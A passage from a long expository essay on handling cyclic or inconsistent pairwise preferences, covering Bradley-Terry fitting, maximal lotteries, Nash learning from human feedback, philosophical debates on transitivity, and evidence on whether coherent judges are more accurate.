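p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

They proved that fitting the model minimises the average of this divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If some set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the divergence can be 0 for every pair and the weights do not affect the ideal result. If no set does, the fit must be wrong about some pairs, and it tends to be less wrong about the pairs people compared most.

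More data does not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of artificial preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing the nearest fit. They then trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. With more comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores, measured against the nearest fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preference shares fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for the unaltered preferences, which the model could fit.

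They also find that some set of scores will always fit the preferences if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. Producing the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence, and the model may then fit badly. A good fit to data from two independent sources results from how the data was collected, so it is not evidence that anyone's own preferences are free of cycles.

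### How the choice of questions picks the winner

Suppose people prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. If the researcher asks about each pair equally often, every option wins half of its comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split for every pair and doesn't represent the cycle.

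Now suppose the researcher asks about A and B ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, and people's preferences stay exactly the same. By symmetry, C's score is 0 and the scores of A and B are x and −x. The predicted wins for A must equal its actual wins:

10/(1 + e^(−2x)) + 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = 10 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 7

The solution is x = 0.29, so A scores 0.29, C scores 0 and B scores −0.29. The model predicts that people prefer A to B 64% of the time, close to the true 67%, and A to C 57% of the time, but the true figure for A over C is 33%.

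| Pair asked about ten times as often | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A and B | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0 | A |
| B and C | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 | B |
| C and A | −0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | C |

Whoever chooses how often to ask each question can therefore choose the winner without changing or discarding any answers. This could easily happen by accident, for example if a website shows some pairs more often than others. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same proportions would not change the result, but it would make the researcher more confident in it.

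Much smaller differences in sampling can matter when two scores are close. If we treat 2, 4 and 16 in the running example as odds and ask about every pair equally often, the scores are 0.19 for C, 0.18 for B and −0.38 for A. C leads B by much less than it did under least squares, because raising the odds from 4 to 16 only raises the share from 80% to 94%. Asking about B and C 2% more often than about the other pairs would put B first.

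A researcher can remove this effect by giving every pair the same total weight, however often people compared it. In the symmetrical cycle, that restores the three-way tie. But this works only if people compared every pair at least a few times. Weighting can't make up for missing pairs, and a reward model has to score responses that people mostly never compared with one another.

### Estimating the cyclic part

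Instead of forcing the data into scores, one can add the cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry model. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, do this by changing the prediction to

1/(1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j) + c(i,j)))

where c(i,j) is the cyclic part for the pair, and each option's cyclic parts add up to 0. In the symmetrical cycle, with plenty of answers on every pair, the scores would all be close to 0 and the cyclic parts close to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Asking about A and B more often would make the estimate for that pair more precise, but it would no longer push A into first place.

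Together, the scores and the cyclic parts have as many free values as there are pairs, so they could fit all the random noise in the data. Okahara and colleagues therefore start by assuming that most of the independent cyclic patterns are close to 0. The model pulls weakly supported patterns towards 0, while strongly supported ones can stay large. It also gives an uncertainty range for each part and a probability that the underlying preferences are transitive. In a fuller version, the researcher can add attributes of each pair that might explain part of the cycle.

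A simulation compared the intransitive model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on contests among ten competitors, with 20 contests for each pair. The ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds for a pair only 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the intransitive model. The test favoured the intransitive model because the simulated data came from that model and contained large cycles. For the score part alone, the ordinary model's intervals contained the true value 92% of the time. A researcher who wants only scores may therefore lose little by using the ordinary model when every pair has been compared equally often, as here, but should not trust its prediction for a particular pair.

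Okahara and colleagues also reanalysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. The score part made up 57% of the squared total and the cyclic part 43%. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. These two patterns explained 82% of the score part but only 34% of the cyclic part. Every sample from the fitted model contained a cycle, so no order of the ten birds could agree with all the pairwise results. The evidence against such an order was much weaker for a group of nine guanacos with 503 recorded interactions, where the model gave a 63% probability that an order exists.

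The amount of computation the model needs rises steeply with the number of options, which makes it hard to use on long lists. If nobody has compared a pair, the cyclic part for that pair is an extrapolation. A researcher who needs a single ranking can still sort the options by their scores, but that discards the estimated cyclic part.

An estimated cyclic part may also have more than one cause. Among the canaries, dominance between males and females could reverse during the breeding season, and the analysis combined fights from the whole period. Part of the 43% may come from merging different seasons, just as the academic adviser's cycle came from merging different days.

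## Keeping the inconsistency instead of repairing it

Some economists, voting theorists and philosophers argue that we often don't need a single ranking. They would leave the judge's answers as they are and draw only the conclusions the answers support, even if some pairs stay undecided or the final choice depends on a random draw.

### Keeping only uncontradicted choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule economists can use to judge what is good for someone whose choices conflict. They think choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal a deeper objective. On this view, there is no hidden preference that could show which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. Their rule therefore counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

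One of their examples is a cycle with an extra piece of information:

| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

This person never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so the rule ranks A above B and B above C. It does not rank A against C, because the person chose C from the pair and A from the full set. A is therefore the only option that no other option beats.

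The last row breaks the circle, and any other choice from the full set would have broken it too. If the person had taken C, the rule would have dropped B over C, leaving C as the only unbeaten option. The rule can never produce a circle if we know what the person chooses from every finite set of options. When offered all the options in a circle, the person has to choose one of them. The rule then drops the comparison in which another option beats it, because the person chose it with that other option available.

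Bernheim and Rangel point out that without the last row, the rule reproduces the circle and rejects every option. The judge in the running example has given only pairwise judgements, so the researcher would have to ask which option the judge would take if all three were available. Any answer gives a single winner and leaves one pairwise judgement undecided instead of reversing it. However, the judge may find the question hard, since they have already said that each option is worse than one of the others.

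Bernheim and Rangel prove that any relation that ranks a pair theirs leaves unranked will sometimes place an option the person chose below another that was available. Even so, their relation may rank very few pairs. In another of their examples, a person picks strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it has thirty. Strawberry jam and buying nothing then both count as acceptable choices when there are thirty flavours. Observing the person in more situations can only remove pairs from the ranking, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that choices might be almost useless as a guide if we included every conceivable situation. They let the analyst exclude some, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person. The choices don't show which situations to exclude, so the analyst still needs the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

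### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, uses pairwise answers alone. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, he assumes that the judge has a consistent preference and sometimes makes mistakes. His rule infers that x is at least as good as y only if both of these conditions hold for every option z:

- if the judge rates z at least as good as x, the judge also rates z at least as good as y;
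- if the judge rates y at least as good as z, the judge also rates x at least as good as z.

If the judge never calls two options equal, the transitive core keeps an answer only when it is not part of any circle of three. In the running example, the three answers form such a circle, so the transitive core is empty. Their strengths of 1, 2 and 4 make no difference, because the transitive core uses only the direction of each answer. Any rule that uses only direction and ignores the names of the options must treat these three answers alike.

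A single answer can leave most pairs undecided under the transitive core. Suppose a judge compares five jobs, and nine of the ten answers fit the order P, Q, R, S, T, from best to worst, but the judge prefers T to P. Slater's rule would reverse that one answer and return the full order. The transitive core keeps only Q over R, R over S and Q over S, and leaves the other seven pairs undecided. Nishimura, who uses an example of this form, suggests that the odd answer may well be a mistake, but his rule does not put P back at the top.

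The core does much better when a judge fails to notice small differences. Suppose a judge likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Given cups with 0, 1, 2 and 3 lumps, the judge calls neighbouring cups equal and otherwise prefers the sweeter one. The core ranks 1 lump above 0 because the judge finds 2 lumps better than 0 but no better than 1. It ranks the other neighbouring pairs in the same way, and so recovers the whole order. Nishimura proves a general version for judges with a fixed threshold, as long as the best and worst options differ by more than twice that threshold.

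This does not work for the first participant in Tversky's gambling experiment, who chose between neighbouring gambles by the size of the prize instead of calling them equal. Each of his majority choices is part of a cycle of three, so the core is empty.

Nishimura shows that his rule is the only one that satisfies six conditions. Two of them are that the rule never infers a preference the judge did not express, and that it keeps every answer that is not part of any cycle. A rule that produces a fuller order must violate at least one of the six.

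### Every utility function that fits

Another way to avoid choosing one utility function is to use all of those that fit. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) does this for options that differ on several criteria. The judge compares a few options, and the method considers every utility function that agrees with these comparisons. Each function must add up separate values for the criteria and never give an option a lower value when it improves on one of them. An option is "necessarily" at least as good as another if all these functions give it at least as high a value, and "possibly" at least as good if at least one does.

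The three jobs from earlier are scored on pay, interest and location, and any of them could come first before the judge compares them. If the judge then prefers A to B and B to C, many utility functions fit both answers, such as the sum of the scores with pay counted double. All of these functions rank A above C, so that preference is necessary. The method also applies to jobs the judge has never seen. A new job that equals A on pay and location and beats it on interest is necessarily at least as good as A and better than B and C.

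If the judge then says that C is better than A, no function fits all three answers. Every preference becomes "necessary", because no fitting function contradicts it, and no preference is "possible". Greco and colleagues call both relations meaningless in this case and suggest two ways to continue.

The judge can accept some error, so that the method admits functions that fit the answers approximately. Greco and colleagues attach this error to each option's value, so each option still has a single adjusted value, and comparing single values can't produce a cycle. The approach can therefore help with transitive answers that don't fit the additive model, but not with a cycle.

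Alternatively, the method can find the smallest sets of answers that could be removed so that a utility function fits the rest, and ask the judge to choose among them. For the three jobs, removing any one answer is enough. The judge then faces the same choice as under Slater's rule, and using a set of utility functions was supposed to avoid that choice. Someone could keep the functions from all three repairs, but then for every pair of jobs, some functions would rank one higher and some the other.

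### Choosing by lottery

If someone has to choose now, they can draw lots, with chances that depend on the answers. A maximal lottery sets each option's chance so that no single option beats the draw on average. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. In an election, one option's advantage over another is its margin of victory. For a single judge who gives ratios, *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency* (Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk, 2024) uses the logarithm of the ratio instead.

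In the running example, let a, b and c be the chances of drawing A, B and C. The draw's average advantage is

over A: 4c − b

over B: a − 2c

over C: 2b − 4a

None of these may be negative, so b is at most 4c, 2c is at most a, and 2a is at most b. Together these give

4c ≤ 2a ≤ b ≤ 4c

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. This means a is twice c and b is four times c. The chances add up to 1, so they are 2/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The draw's average advantage over each option is exactly 0. Against C, for example, the draw loses by 4 when it produces A, which happens two times in seven, and wins by 2 when it produces B, which happens four times in seven.

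C came first under least squares but has the smallest chance here. C beats A so heavily that a small chance of drawing C is enough to stop A from beating the draw. A larger chance would let B beat the draw. In any circle of three, an option's chance is proportional to the strength of the answer between the other two. Oddly, if the judge had said that C was worth 64 times A instead of 16, C's chance would fall from 1/7 to 1/9.

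The chances also depend on how we measure the strength of each answer. If we treat 2, 4 and 16 as odds and use the difference between the shares for and against, the chances are 33% for A, 49% for B and 18% for C. If we use only the direction of each answer, each option has a one-third chance.

A maximal lottery always exists, which can be shown with a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option is preferred wins points from the other equal to the strength of the preference. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has a mixed strategy that no reply can beat on average, and that strategy is a maximal lottery.

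The lottery also protects against near-copies. Adding a second, equally good version of B would split B's 4/7 between the two versions and leave the chances of A and C unchanged, whereas under least squares it displaced C from first place. Brandl and Brandt combine this kind of protection with another condition: if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. They prove that no rule without lotteries can meet both conditions. If the condition on near-copies is made slightly stronger and some mild technical conditions are added, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets them all. The proof assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking, so it is only suggestive for a single judge with inconsistent judgements.

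The main objection is that two times in seven the lottery gives the judge A, even though the judge said C is worth 16 times as much. Knowing that no option beats the lottery on average is little comfort to someone who draws once and has to live with the result. The argument works better for repeated choices. Over 700 similar decisions, the lottery would select A about 200 times, B about 400 times and C about 100 times.

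### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models make such repeated choices, and they already draw their responses at random. A reward model gives each response a score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers first fit this preference model to people's comparisons and then look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing language models can do better by changing only its own responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the goal as a language model that wins on average against any opponent. Such a language model is a maximal lottery over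 responses.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the equilibrium has to mix several responses if people do not prefer any one response to all the others. In the symmetrical cycle, where people prefer each response to the next in two-thirds of comparisons, the equilibrium uses each response a third of the time. Asking about A and B ten times as often made A the winner under the Bradley-Terry fit, but it would not do so here, because a sufficiently flexible preference model can learn each pair's share separately.

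Nash learning remains an alternative to training with a reward model, which Raheja and Pochhi call the canonical approach. They present Nash learning as a way to handle preferences that are not transitive. Research on it is active. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several newer training algorithms, including one with more than two players, and applies the idea to models that generate images. It also describes the original method as regularised, meaning that a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The result is therefore a compromise between the maximal lottery and what the starting model would have produced.

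### Cycles that are true

A cycle can also be a correct description of the world. Dice are intransitive if each one usually rolls higher than the next, all the way round a circle. Carpitella and colleagues give an example with three investments, which we can turn into dice whose faces show the return in per cent:

| Die | Faces | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Green, 5 times in 9 |
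| Green | 5, 5, 5, 5, −1, −1 | Blue, 2 times in 3 |
| Blue | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Red, 2 times in 3 |

A fund manager who always prefers the investment more likely to bring the higher return will give circular answers about the three investments without making any mistake. Each has an average return of 3%, so a utility function based on averages would correctly rate their averages as equal, but that wouldn't help someone choose the investment most likely to beat a known alternative. The manager's aim is still questionable, since repeatedly switching to the investment that usually beats the current one would bring no gain on average and would incur a fee each time.

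The maximal lottery for this example gives red and green a chance of 3/7 each and blue 1/7. Carpitella and colleagues conclude that a manager with €7 million should put €3 million into red, €3 million into green and €1 million into blue. They claim that this portfolio is the most likely to beat any other. This is a mistake, because dividing the money is different from drawing one investment at random. The divided portfolio returns more than blue's certain 3% only when red shows a 9, which happens one time in three.

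More broadly, the group objects that standard methods treat inconsistent answers as flawed even when they are valid. An earlier paper by Carpitella, Kratochvíl, Pištěk and a colleague, *Multi-criteria decision analysis without consistency in pairwise comparisons*, warns that experts may distort their judgements if they have to revise them. But the newer method does not keep the cycle either. It gives each option a weight inversely proportional to how many times better the draw is than that option on average. In the running example, the weights are 0.53 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.22 for A. These weights are a utility function, and they rank B above A even though the judge preferred A to B.

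Carpitella and colleagues compared this method with Saaty's on 50,000 random tables of five options. The two methods agreed on a best option more than 95% of the time when the consistency ratio was at most 0.1, but only about 58% of the time when it was close to 1. The choice of method therefore still matters when inconsistent answers are accepted.

### Temkin and Rachels on "better than"

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels claim, more radically, that "better than" is not transitive. A slightly milder pain that lasts many times as long seems worse than a year of torture. A pain that is slightly milder again and lasts many times longer still seems worse than that. The steps can continue until the pain is only a mild headache that lasts for an immense time. Every step seems to make things worse, yet the year of torture seems worse than the headache. If all these judgements are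 true, "worse than" goes in a circle, and so does "better than".

Temkin's explanation is that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Which of two similarly intense pains is worse depends on how long they last, but torture is worse than a headache because it is more intense. Tversky saw a similar switch between attributes as a shortcut that can go wrong, whereas Temkin thinks the value of an option may really depend on what it is compared with.

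The main reply, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that transitivity is part of what a comparative like "better than" means. If one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first must be taller than the third. On this view, at least one of the judgements about pain must be false. That is plausible, because nobody can properly imagine an immense duration, and people easily neglect small differences in intensity that add up. If there is a limit to how bad a mild headache can be, however long it lasts, then some step in the series does not make things worse.

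The dice weaken the argument from meaning, because "usually beats" also sounds like a comparative and is not transitive. Broome's side therefore has to show that "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is. But judgements about unimaginably long headaches are weak evidence against a principle that almost all other reasoning about value relies on. Even if Broome is right, his argument shows only that some judgement in the series is false, and a repair policy would still have to choose which one to change.

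If Temkin and Rachels are right, some targets are circular. Any utility function for such a target would get at least one pair wrong, whichever repair the researcher chose, because the cycle that the repair removes is part of the target.

### A default is still a policy

Someone who leaves a pair undecided still ends up with one of the two options. Suppose an adviser tells the dean's candidate that the answers do not settle which contract is best. The candidate will probably keep their current contract or take the first one the dean offers. The dean can then control the outcome by choosing the starting point, just as a researcher can control which option wins by leaving out a question.

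Undecided pairs can also cost the candidate money. Suppose the candidate can't decide between A and B, or between A plus $60 and B. If the candidate starts with A plus $60 and accepts any exchange that isn't clearly for the worse, the dean can swap it for B, and then swap B for plain A, leaving the candidate $60 poorer. Bernheim and Rangel prove that an adviser who follows their rule is safe from such money pumps, but the adviser must treat an undecided pair as a reason not to move. That protects the candidate from the dean's exchanges and gives the starting point even more influence.

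A maximal lottery removes the advantage of the starting point, but only if the draw is binding. Before the draw, no single option looks better on average than the lottery. If the candidate draws A and can still trade, they would pay to exchange it for C, and the money pump can begin. A binding draw prevents this because the candidate must refuse an exchange they would prefer at that moment.

A researcher who reports an unresolved cycle should therefore also say what will happen if nobody resolves it, and who chose that default. If the choice is important and made only once, asking the judge to choose from all the options at once takes little effort and may make a default unnecessary.

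## Testing whether a consistent utility function is also correct

Consistency can't show that a utility function is any better than its exact opposite. Suppose a researcher repairs the judgements and gets a utility function u, and the preferences it implies have no cycles. Reversing every preference, so that A over B becomes B over A, creates no cycles either, because if u fits a set of answers, −u fits the opposite answers equally well.

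This is also true of inconsistent answers. If we reverse all three answers in the running example, Kendall's coefficient is still 0, Saaty's ratio is still 2.8 and the cyclic part is still 78% of the total. But least squares now puts A first and C last, instead of C first and A last. Ten options can be ordered without ties in 3,628,800 ways, all of them perfectly coherent, and at most one of these orders matches the target.

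If the target is a set of scores, answers that match it exactly must be coherent, so a cycle proves that at least one answer is wrong.

Kenneth Hammond thought ignoring the difference between coherence and correspondence (accuracy) had confused the study of human judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly checked people's answers against logic and probability theory, found many violations and drew pessimistic conclusions. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues mostly checked whether people's rules of thumb predict real events, and were more optimistic. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups measured different things.

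### What least squares removes and what it keeps

We can work out exactly which errors a least-squares repair removes. Suppose every option has a true score, and a judge compares each pair of n options once. Each logarithm contains an independent error with variance σ². Since a fitted score is the average of an option's row, the fitted difference between options i and j is

[2 × y(i,j) + the sum of (y(i,k) + y(k,j)) over every other option k] / n

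The direct answer counts twice, and each route through a third option counts once. The direct answer contributes 4σ² to the variance of the sum, and each of the n − 2 indirect routes contributes 2σ². The total is 2nσ², and dividing by n² gives

variance of the error in a fitted difference = 2σ²/n

With ten options, this is a fifth of the variance of a single answer, so the typical error is 45% as large.

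Suppose the judge also has a bias that adds a fixed amount b(i) to option i in every comparison. Each comparison of i with j then includes the difference b(i) − b(j). These differences sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, just as score differences do, so the bias creates no cycle. The fitted scores include the full bias, however many options there are.

For example, suppose a judge compares ten research proposals, and the judge's errors are normally distributed and typically amount to a factor of 2. Proposal P is really worth twice as much as proposal Q. The judge may also know Q's author and overrate Q by a factor of 3.

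| | Chance that a single answer favours P | Chance that the fitted scores favour P |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 84% | 99% |
| Judge overrates Q by a factor of 3 | 28% | 10% |

The repair makes the unbiased judge almost certain to rank P above Q, but makes the biased judge more likely to rank them in the wrong order. For any given set of random errors, the bias changes neither Saaty's ratio nor the size of the cyclic part. Kendall's coefficient could even improve, because a bias that spreads the options further apart makes accidental reversals rarer.

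If true scores exist, least squares guarantees that the fitted differences are never further from the true ones than the judge's answers were, in total squared error. This error falls by the sum of squares of the cyclic part. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better order. Suppose the judge in the running example was exactly right about the first two pairs and wrong only about C and A. Least squares then reduces the total squared error from 49 to about 33, but the fitted scores order none of the three pairs correctly, while the judge ordered two correctly.

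Inconsistency therefore measures the error that the repair has removed, and is a poor guide to the error that remains. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the cyclic part is statistically independent of the error left in the scores. So if two equally noisy judges have consistency ratios of 0.02 and 0.09, we have no reason to trust the first judge's scores more. The ratio helps only when some judges are noisier than others, because it is then evidence of which ones are noisier.

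### Habits that look like preferences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds the same problem in the Bradley-Terry model. The paper is about people who compare language models' responses, often with little time to check them. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

default(i,j) + attention(i,j) × (true value of i − true value of j)

The default covers habits unrelated to value, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. Attention measures how much of the difference in true value influences the choice. If attention is the same for every pair and the default gives each response a fixed bonus, then scoring each response as its true value multiplied by attention, plus its bonus, reproduces the choices perfectly. These scores still rank a worse response higher whenever its extra bonus is larger than the difference in true value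 multiplied by attention.

If attention varies between pairs, fitting scores can put the wrong option first even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example based on Xing's, A is truly best, B is next and C is worst. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. If they compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 120 comparisons and B about 128, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs would follow all three majorities and rank the options correctly.

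Collecting more answers of the same kind does not show whether a utility function is correct. Xing proves that any proposed true values fit the data exactly under some set of defaults, which resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about rewards and planners. For example, if people choose a misleading response over an honest one half the time, the two may be about equally good or people may have missed the flaw, and the shares are the same in both cases.

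Xing also measured the cyclic part in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models, and the cyclic part was 4.2% of the squared total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where scores fitted perfectly apart from sampling noise. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The excess may also come from merging votes by many people on many prompts. The remaining 96% fits a set of scores, but we can't tell from this whether voters were rewarding correct responses or attractive ones.

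### Are more consistent judges more accurate?

Most of the direct evidence on this is about probabilities rather than preferences. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory, such as the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 1.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested whether a group's average estimate improves when more coherent people are given more weight. They reanalysed data from 58 students who had rated how likely various statements were to be true. For example, the students rated the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was, where the last probability should equal the sum of the first two. Giving more weight to coherent students reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. In data from 2,858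 people who estimated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, the reduction was up to 38.0%. Both figures are for the best of many combinations of group size and weighting formula. Collins and colleagues made every person's answers coherent before averaging them, so that correction does not explain the gains.

They suggest two reasons why the weighting works. The turtle problems have to be solved with probability theory, so people who applied it properly were both coherent and right. In the general-knowledge task, coherence was more a sign of who knew the answer, because someone who is certain about Armstrong will answer all the related questions coherently without trying.

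Coherence was a better clue to accuracy when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. When they came one after another, people who didn't know the answer could still make their figures add up. Moss's advice that judges should not try to be consistent makes sense for the same reason, because trying hides which judges know the answer. Collins and colleagues also found that coherence on other questions was a much weaker guide to accuracy than coherence on the question itself, especially for general knowledge.

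The method can also give heavy weight to people who know nothing. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but inaccurate. With the heaviest weighting, error rose slightly in the largest groups, because these were more likely to include such a person. A judge who calls all the options equally good would cause the same problem with pairwise judgements, since every ratio is 1 and the consistency ratio is a perfect 0.

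Researchers can also test the value of consistency by comparing a judge with a consistent copy of that judge. In judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to a judge's past predictions and then uses the formula instead of the judge. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this with clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The formula applies the judge's usual policy without the day-to-day variation, so it removes random error but keeps any bias the judge applies regularly. These tests also concern predictions of facts.

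### Why the evidence conflicts

Other studies found no link between consistency and accuracy. Arkes and colleagues cite a survey that asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about the risks of prostate cancer and the reliability of a screening test. The respondents' consistency did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The researchers asked 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts to estimate how often different combinations of three cards would occur in 1,000 deals. For example, the cards can come from one, two or three suits, so the estimates for those three cases should add up to 1,000. The participants also answered matching questions about coloured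 balls in an urn.

Coherence and accuracy measured from the same answers can be correlated simply because exactly right answers are always coherent. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, which gave 30 correlations for each group. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and none was significantly negative. Experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but the link also existed among novices, so poker experience can't fully explain it.

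Their model assumes that people estimate a probability by imagining or remembering a few cases. If the event occurs in M out of N cases, the estimate is

(M + 1)/(N + 2)

For three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the estimates add up on average to (N + 3)/(N + 2). That is 1.33 for someone who imagines one case per question and 1.08 for someone who imagines ten. The second person is more coherent, and also more accurate, because ten cases give a better estimate than one. The 1 and 2 added in the formula for each estimate pull it towards 50%. According to Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, this adjustment makes people more accurate when they have few cases to go on, but it also makes their probabilities incoherent.

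In this model, coherence and accuracy are linked because people differ in how many cases they imagine, and so in how much random error they make. This matches the least squares result, where consistency is informative only if judges differ in how noisy they are. The link weakens if people differ mainly in their information or biases. For example, Zhu and colleagues point out that experts could have more accurate beliefs without imagining more cases, which would make them more accurate but no more coherent.

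The model also explains why the survey of economists found no link. It predicts a true correlation of only 0.09 between the measures used there, and a 21% chance that a survey of that size would detect it, so the survey would probably have found nothing even if the link exists. The card experiment is better evidence, at least for probabilities. For preferences, Zhu and colleagues say the link between transitive choices and accuracy still has to be tested.

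### Good choices that break the rules

Arkes and colleagues also give examples about choices. In one, Houston, McNamara and Steer calculate the best choices for an animal in winter, which can starve or be eaten. It can feed in three places, A, B and C, which differ in the chance of finding food and the danger from predators. For a range of energy reserves, the animal maximises its fitness by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C. Any repair of that cycle would replace a correct choice with a wrong one. The result comes from a model, so it shows that the best choices can form a cycle but not how often they do.

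Berg, Eckel and Johnson ran an experiment with more than 800 people. Participants whose choices were inconsistent over time or violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, earned more on average than those whose choices did not. However, these inconsistencies are not cycles, and earnings are only one measure of the quality of a choice.

Another well-known example is take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed for judging which of two things is larger or more valuable. To guess which of two companies is worth more, someone using the rule checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether each company is listed on a stock exchange. They stop at the first clue on which the companies differ and choose the company it favours. Across 20 datasets from fields including economics and biology, take-the-best was right 71%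 of the time, compared with 68% for linear regression, which weighs all the clues together and, unlike take-the-best, can't violate transitivity.

This is weaker evidence against consistency than it seems. If every clue has a known yes-or-no answer and the order of the clues is fixed, take-the-best ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, so it never produces a cycle. Cycles become possible when someone skips a clue because a value is missing or two values are too close. The 71% is good evidence for simple rules, but it concerns judgements of fact and doesn't show that breaking transitivity made the rule more accurate.

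*New results on inconsistency indices* (Grzybowski, 2015) shows that an extra mistake can make the fitted weights more accurate. In its example, a judge compares four options, J, K, L and M, whose true weights are 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. After the judge makes three mistakes, Saaty's method gives weights with an average error of 15.7% and places L above K. When the judge makes a fourth mistake by overstating how much better K is than L, the average error falls to 10.6% and K moves back above L.

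The earlier errors had made K look too weak against J and L too strong against M. The new error happens to push K and L the other way, but it also makes the answers less consistent, increasing the sum of squares of the cyclic part by about 73%. A researcher who saw only the inconsistency would probably have asked the judge to correct the answer that was offsetting the earlier errors. Grzybowski therefore distinguishes between the inconsistency of the answers, the trustworthiness of the judge and the usefulness of the answers for estimating the weights. This constructed case shows that lowering inconsistency need not bring the result closer to the truth, though a single case can't show how often the three diverge.

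Lowering inconsistency reliably brings the result closer to the judge's own answers. In *On the Properties of the Priority Deriving Procedure*, Kułakowski (2014) proves that, under Saaty's method, if the direct and indirect answers in the worst triple differ by a factor of f, no fitted ratio differs from the judge's answer by more than that factor. When f is 1.2, the weights reproduce every answer to within 20%. Kułakowski uses this closeness to measure the quality of a ranking. It is a useful check that the ranking represents what the judge said, but reversing all the judge's answers would give the same score, so it doesn't test whether the ranking is correct.

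### Coherent preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, but the fitted functions still contained trade-offs that most people would find objectionable, such as valuing human lives differently depending on the country.

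Later critics pointed out that a model forced to pick one of two outcomes can't answer that they are equally good, so a slight habit may look like a preference. If the model habitually favours the name of a country, the habit acts as a fixed bonus for that country and fits a utility function perfectly. Coherent answers therefore can't show whether the model values lives in different countries differently or only tends to answer that way. Researchers could learn more by letting the model say that two outcomes are equal, rewording the questions, and checking whether it makes the same trade-offs when it carries out a task.

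### Tests for each target

The right test depends on what the utility function is supposed to match. If it is supposed to match the judge's later choices, a researcher can hold out some of the pairs, fit the function to the rest, and see how often it predicts the held-out answers. With 15 options there are 105 pairs, so one could fit the function to 84 and test it on the other 21. If the judge answered some pairs more than once, all the answers about a held-out pair must be held out together, or the function will be tested on a pair it was fitted to.

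If the judge answers against their own preference 10% of the time, even a perfect function would match only about 90% of single answers, so the result should be compared with 90% rather than 100%. Small tests are also imprecise. If the function correctly predicts 17 of 21 pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. Repeating the test with different held-out pairs uses the data better, but it doesn't replace collecting more.

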